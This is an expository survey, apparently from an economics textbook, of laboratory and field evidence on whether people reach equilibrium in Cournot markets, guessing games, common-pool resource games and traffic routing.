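Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, used the payoffs of Example A with 99 in place of 12. Four people each ran a firm that could produce up to 100 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price was 100 minus total output, but never below zero. In the only equilibrium, each firm produces 19.8 units, for a total of 79.2. Joint profit is highest at a total of 49.5 units, and in equilibrium the firms earn 64% of that maximum.

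Each group played 40 rounds. The participants knew how costs and prices worked, and after each round they saw the total output of the other three firms. An on-screen calculator could show them the best response to any total. In six groups, everyone could change output in every round. In six other groups, each participant had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their previous output. Best responses converge to the equilibrium with these random delays but never settle without them.

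The delays made no visible difference. Over the last 20 rounds, total output averaged 84.0 without delays and 82.6 with them. Its standard deviation within a group over those rounds averaged about 8 without delays and 10 with them, so the groups without delays, which should have been unstable, were slightly steadier.

This happened because the participants did not play full best responses. In the groups without delays, a regression shows that participants on average closed 43.7% of the gap to their best response and 32.4% of the gap to the other firms' average output. The second adjustment cancels out when we add up the four firms. With the first, any deviation in total output is multiplied from one round to the next by

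$$1 - 2.5 \times 0.437 \approx -0.09,$$

compared with $-1.5$ for full best responses. The observed correlation between successive totals was $-0.04$.

Total output was only about 5% above the equilibrium, but this reduced profits considerably. Participants earned 37.84 German marks on average, including a fixed payment of 12, so they made 25.84 from profits. They would have made 31.36 at the equilibrium and 49 at the joint optimum. The excess output had a large effect because the margin between price and cost is just 19.8 at the equilibrium, and each extra unit of total output lowers it by 1.

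### Two firms and several equilibria

Two-firm experiments seem to show the opposite. Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, compared duopolies with stable and unstable equilibria. After a few periods, participants played the interior equilibria that are stable under best responses, but not the unstable interior equilibria or the stable boundary equilibria. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Cournot Competition*, deviations from the stable interior equilibria were very small.

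But these duopolies also differed in their number of equilibria. If an interior equilibrium of a two-firm Cournot game is unstable under best responses, it has index $-1$, so the game must have other equilibria, as Example B does. Participants in the four-firm game had only one equilibrium to find, while those in the unstable duopolies had several.

Gradual adjustment in Example B almost always leads to a corner, but participants in Cox and Walker's comparable games seldom chose the boundary quantities. This may be because each participant wanted the other to be the one to stop producing, since a firm that produces nothing earns nothing.

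### Individual choices behind the average

Individual players can deviate from the equilibrium strategy even when the average is close to equilibrium. In the six groups with delays, an index of inequality between the four firms' outputs averaged 0.20 over the last 20 rounds. The index is zero if all firms produce the same amount, as they do in equilibrium, and one if a single firm produces everything. A value of 0.20 corresponds roughly to two firms producing 27 units each and the other two producing 14 each. In one of these groups, a participant repeatedly raised her output to 100, waited for the others to cut back, and then made almost a monopolist's profit.

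Rassenti and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games*, found a larger gap between group and individual behaviour. They studied markets with five sellers who had only private information. Total output, averaged over all periods and experiments, was a little above the equilibrium. But it varied so much over time, and individuals' choices differed so much, that Rassenti and colleagues concluded that play had not converged. Huck and colleagues saw convergence, but with four identical firms. In an earlier version of the five-seller experiments, the least efficient firm's marginal cost parameter was nine times the most efficient firm's, and sellers did not know how large the differences were.

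Average play can also be close to equilibrium while players' choices cycle. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports experiments with two finite games in which each player has three moves and the only equilibrium is mixed. Learning models predict that, if the payoffs are high enough, play will converge in only one of the games, but the experiments found strong cycles and near-equilibrium averages in both. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020) did find that stability mattered in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, which studies a pricing game whose only equilibrium is a spread of different prices. The observed prices were close to that spread when the equilibrium was stable, but tended to be higher when it was unstable.

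### What players know about their rivals

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), a working paper published as a journal article in 1999, used the same four-firm market to test the effect of information. All groups had the random delays. The equilibrium total output was always 79.2, and profits fell to zero at a total of 99.

| What participants knew about demand and costs | Saw each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 rounds | Standard deviation over those rounds |
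|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | No | 82.6 | 10.0 |
| Everything | Yes | 91.6 | 9.6 |
| Only general facts, such as that more output lowers the price | Yes | 96.4 | 14.9 |
| Nothing | No | 93.6 | 23.2 |
| Nothing | Yes | 138.9 | 40.9 |

Each row covers six groups except the third, from which Huck and colleagues excluded a group where one participant produced 99 or 100 units in most of the later rounds and two others stopped producing.

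Participants who saw their rivals' results produced significantly more than those who did not, whether they knew everything about the market or nothing, probably because they imitated the most successful firm. All the firms have the same profit per unit, so if the price is above cost, the firm with the highest output earns the most. Participants who copy that firm raise total output, which lowers everyone's profit. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that players who copy the most successful firm and very rarely make mistakes almost always earn zero profit. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because when each firm produces 24.75 units and earns nothing, any one of them could earn about 153 by halving its output.

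Few people only imitated or only played best responses. Of the 24 participants in the first row, 16 moved significantly towards their best response, but the hypothesis of full adjustment was rejected for 23 of the 24. The participants in the last row lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspected that some of them did not understand the situation.

The payoff formula and its unique equilibrium were the same in all five rows, so the differences in output came from what the participants knew. The equilibrium predicted total output well only when participants knew the market and could not compare themselves with individual rivals. Even then, they had a calculator that could find their best responses, and real firms may not have one.

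### Collusion and the number of firms

Repeated play can move outcomes away from the equilibrium in the other direction. A player may hold back in one round, hoping the others will hold back later. In theory, a known final round removes this incentive, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the first.

In practice, pairs of players often produce less than the equilibrium quantity. In two-firm experiments from 1985 and 1991 that EconPort summarises, quantities typically fell between the equilibrium and the joint optimum. With four firms, Huck and colleagues saw no successful collusion in any group. Some participants cut their output to about 12 units, a one-quarter share of the joint optimum, but the others took advantage of this until those participants gave up.

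*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) lists several experiments that compare collusion in markets with different numbers of firms. Huck and colleagues (2004) found more collusion with two firms than with four, and Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the result. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that, when firms could not communicate, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found that two firms colluded more often than three, although the effect was not significant when the participants were managers.

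The length of an experiment also affects its results. In markets where participants can see and imitate each other, output is very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds. When researchers extended such games to 1,200 rounds, two-firm markets slowly became collusive. But no four-firm market became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets always stayed above the equilibrium. If a two-firm experiment ends after 40 rounds, its average may therefore come from a period when participants were still learning.

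### The guessing game

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, people may start far from it. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked people in groups of 15 to 18 to each choose a number between 0 and 100. The person whose number was closest to $p$ times the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13, and tied winners split the prize. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each round.

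If $p$ is $\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac23$, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. If anyone chose a positive number, the highest number would be above $p$ times the average, and whoever chose it could improve their chances of winning by choosing a lower one.

| $p$ | Participants | Average in round 1 | Winning target in round 1 | Session medians in round 1 | Session medians in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
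| $\tfrac12$ | 48 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 14 to 30 | 0.33 to 2 |
| $\tfrac23$ | 67 | 36.7 | about 25 | 28 to 35 | 3 to 10 |

Nobody chose 0 in the first round of these sessions, and only 6% chose a number below 10. But a participant who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have missed the target by a wide margin, because 0 is a best response only if the others choose very low numbers too.

Nagel explained the first-round choices as the result of a short chain of reasoning. Someone who expects an average of 50 should choose about $50p$, and someone who expects the others to reason this way should choose about $50p^2$. Almost half of the participants chose a number close to one of these two. Continuing the chain indefinitely would lead to the equilibrium, but most people stopped after one or two steps. In later rounds, people did not reason further ahead. The most common choices were still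 about two steps below the previous round's average, and the numbers fell because each round started from a lower average.

Researchers cannot tell from a chosen number alone how a player arrived at it. Müller and Schwieren (2011) tracked participants' eye movements during the game and found that some choices that look like one or two steps of reasoning may come from players who think further ahead but expect others not to.

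Nagel also ran sessions with $p = \tfrac43$, where the game has two equilibria, one with everyone choosing 0 and the other with everyone choosing 100. By the fourth round, 68% of participants chose exactly 100. In the sessions with $p = \tfrac12$, where the only equilibrium is everyone choosing 0, just 3 of 48 participants chose exactly 0 in that round, so having a single equilibrium did not make it easier to reach. With $p = \tfrac43$, the best choice was 100 from the second round on, so participants only had to respond to the previous round, whereas with $p = \tfrac12$ the best choice kept falling.

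### Experiments on a shared resource

Economists use the term rent dissipation for the loss that occurs when too many people exploit a shared resource, as in Example A. Walker, Ostrom and Gardner (1989) tested models of it in laboratory experiments. In a version that they published in 1990, eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and a shared resource. If the group put $X$ tokens into the resource, it returned $23X - \tfrac14X^2$ cents, divided in proportion to the tokens each person had put in. Compared with the safe investment, player $i$ therefore gained

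$$\tfrac14\,x_i\,(72 - X).$$

These payoffs are one quarter of those in Example A with 72 in place of 12. In equilibrium each person puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, while the socially optimal total is 36. The equilibrium yields $\tfrac{32}{81}$, or about 40%, of the highest possible gain.

When each person had 10 tokens per round, groups on average gained close to that 40%. When each had 25 tokens, the equilibrium was the same, but groups overused the resource and gained much less. The smaller endowment limited the possible losses, because a group could put in at most 80 tokens, not far above the 72 at which the gain disappears, compared with 200 under the larger endowment. The near-equilibrium result in the first version may therefore be partly due to the limit on strategies. In both versions, individuals rarely settled at 8 tokens.

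The participants did even worse when overuse could destroy the resource. Walker and Gardner (1991), in *Rent Dissipation and Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, studied repeated games in which the equilibrium carried a real risk of destruction. The participants destroyed the resource in every case, usually quickly. Some of these games had a second equilibrium that carried no such risk and was almost as good as the optimum, but the participants did not settle on it.

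Most participants in such experiments are university students, but in 2000 Juan-Camilo Cárdenas replicated the core findings on shared resources with villagers in remote parts of Colombia. The oil industry also provides evidence, since several firms often drill into the same underground pool. Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found in 1984 that firms cooperated only when there were fewer than five. The East Texas oil fields, which had hundreds of firms, apparently lost all the potential gain. This is consistent with Example A, where the equilibrium payoff falls towards zero as the number of players grows. But real oil fields also differ in geology and law, so they are not a clean test of the model.

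### Supermodularity and convergence

In early experiments, people seemed to reach equilibrium more reliably in supermodular games, where an increase by one player gives the others more reason to increase too. But most of these experiments used games either far from the threshold for supermodularity or very close to it. Chen and Gazzale (2004) set one parameter below, near, at and above the threshold.

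Chen and Gazzale found that games at or just below the supermodularity threshold converged significantly better than games far below it. They found no significant improvement between just below the threshold and the threshold itself, or from going far beyond it. Play can also approach equilibrium without supermodularity. The four-firm Cournot game is not supermodular, because each firm's best response falls when the others produce more, yet average output ended up close to equilibrium.

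### Traffic on real roads

Researchers cannot set the payoffs of drivers in a city, so they must estimate them. They can measure how long trips take, but they need a model to calculate how long the same trips would take if someone assigned every driver a route. Field estimates of the price of anarchy therefore always combine data with assumptions.

In 2008, Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong estimated that selfish routing in part of Boston could make total travel time up to 30% longer than the optimum. They used the actual road layout, assumed a formula for how delays grow with traffic, and simulated different numbers of cars. Both the equilibrium and the optimum came from the model, so the study does not show whether drivers actually play the equilibrium.

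In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from Singapore's National Science Experiment, which recorded the daily movements of thousands of students. They worked out each student's mode of transport, route and travel time to school, then estimated the alternative routes and the optimum. They concluded that total travel time was between 1.11 and 1.22 times the optimum. Most students travelled in much the same way every day and could have saved little time by changing their own route while everyone else kept theirs, which is what we would expect near an equilibrium. In *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022), they again asked whether traffic in Singapore settles down.

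Losses are this moderate partly because real alternatives are more alike than the two roads in Pigou's example. On empty roads, the routes that Singapore's commuters consider differ in travel time by a factor of about two at most. In Pigou's example the factor is infinite, because the second road takes no time when empty. Suppose that road instead takes half an hour when empty and an hour when everyone uses it, with travel time rising linearly in between. Everyone still takes it in equilibrium, but splitting the drivers equally between the roads reduces the average time only from 60 minutes to 52.5. The ratio of equilibrium time to optimal time falls from $\tfrac43$ to $\tfrac87$, or about 1.14.

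The price of anarchy also depends on the amount of traffic. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2020) note that empirical studies of real networks find a price of anarchy close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. But they show that even in a network with only three roads between one origin and one destination, the ratio can stay well above 1 at every level of traffic. An estimate for one city at one time of day therefore may not apply to another city, or to the same city at rush hour.
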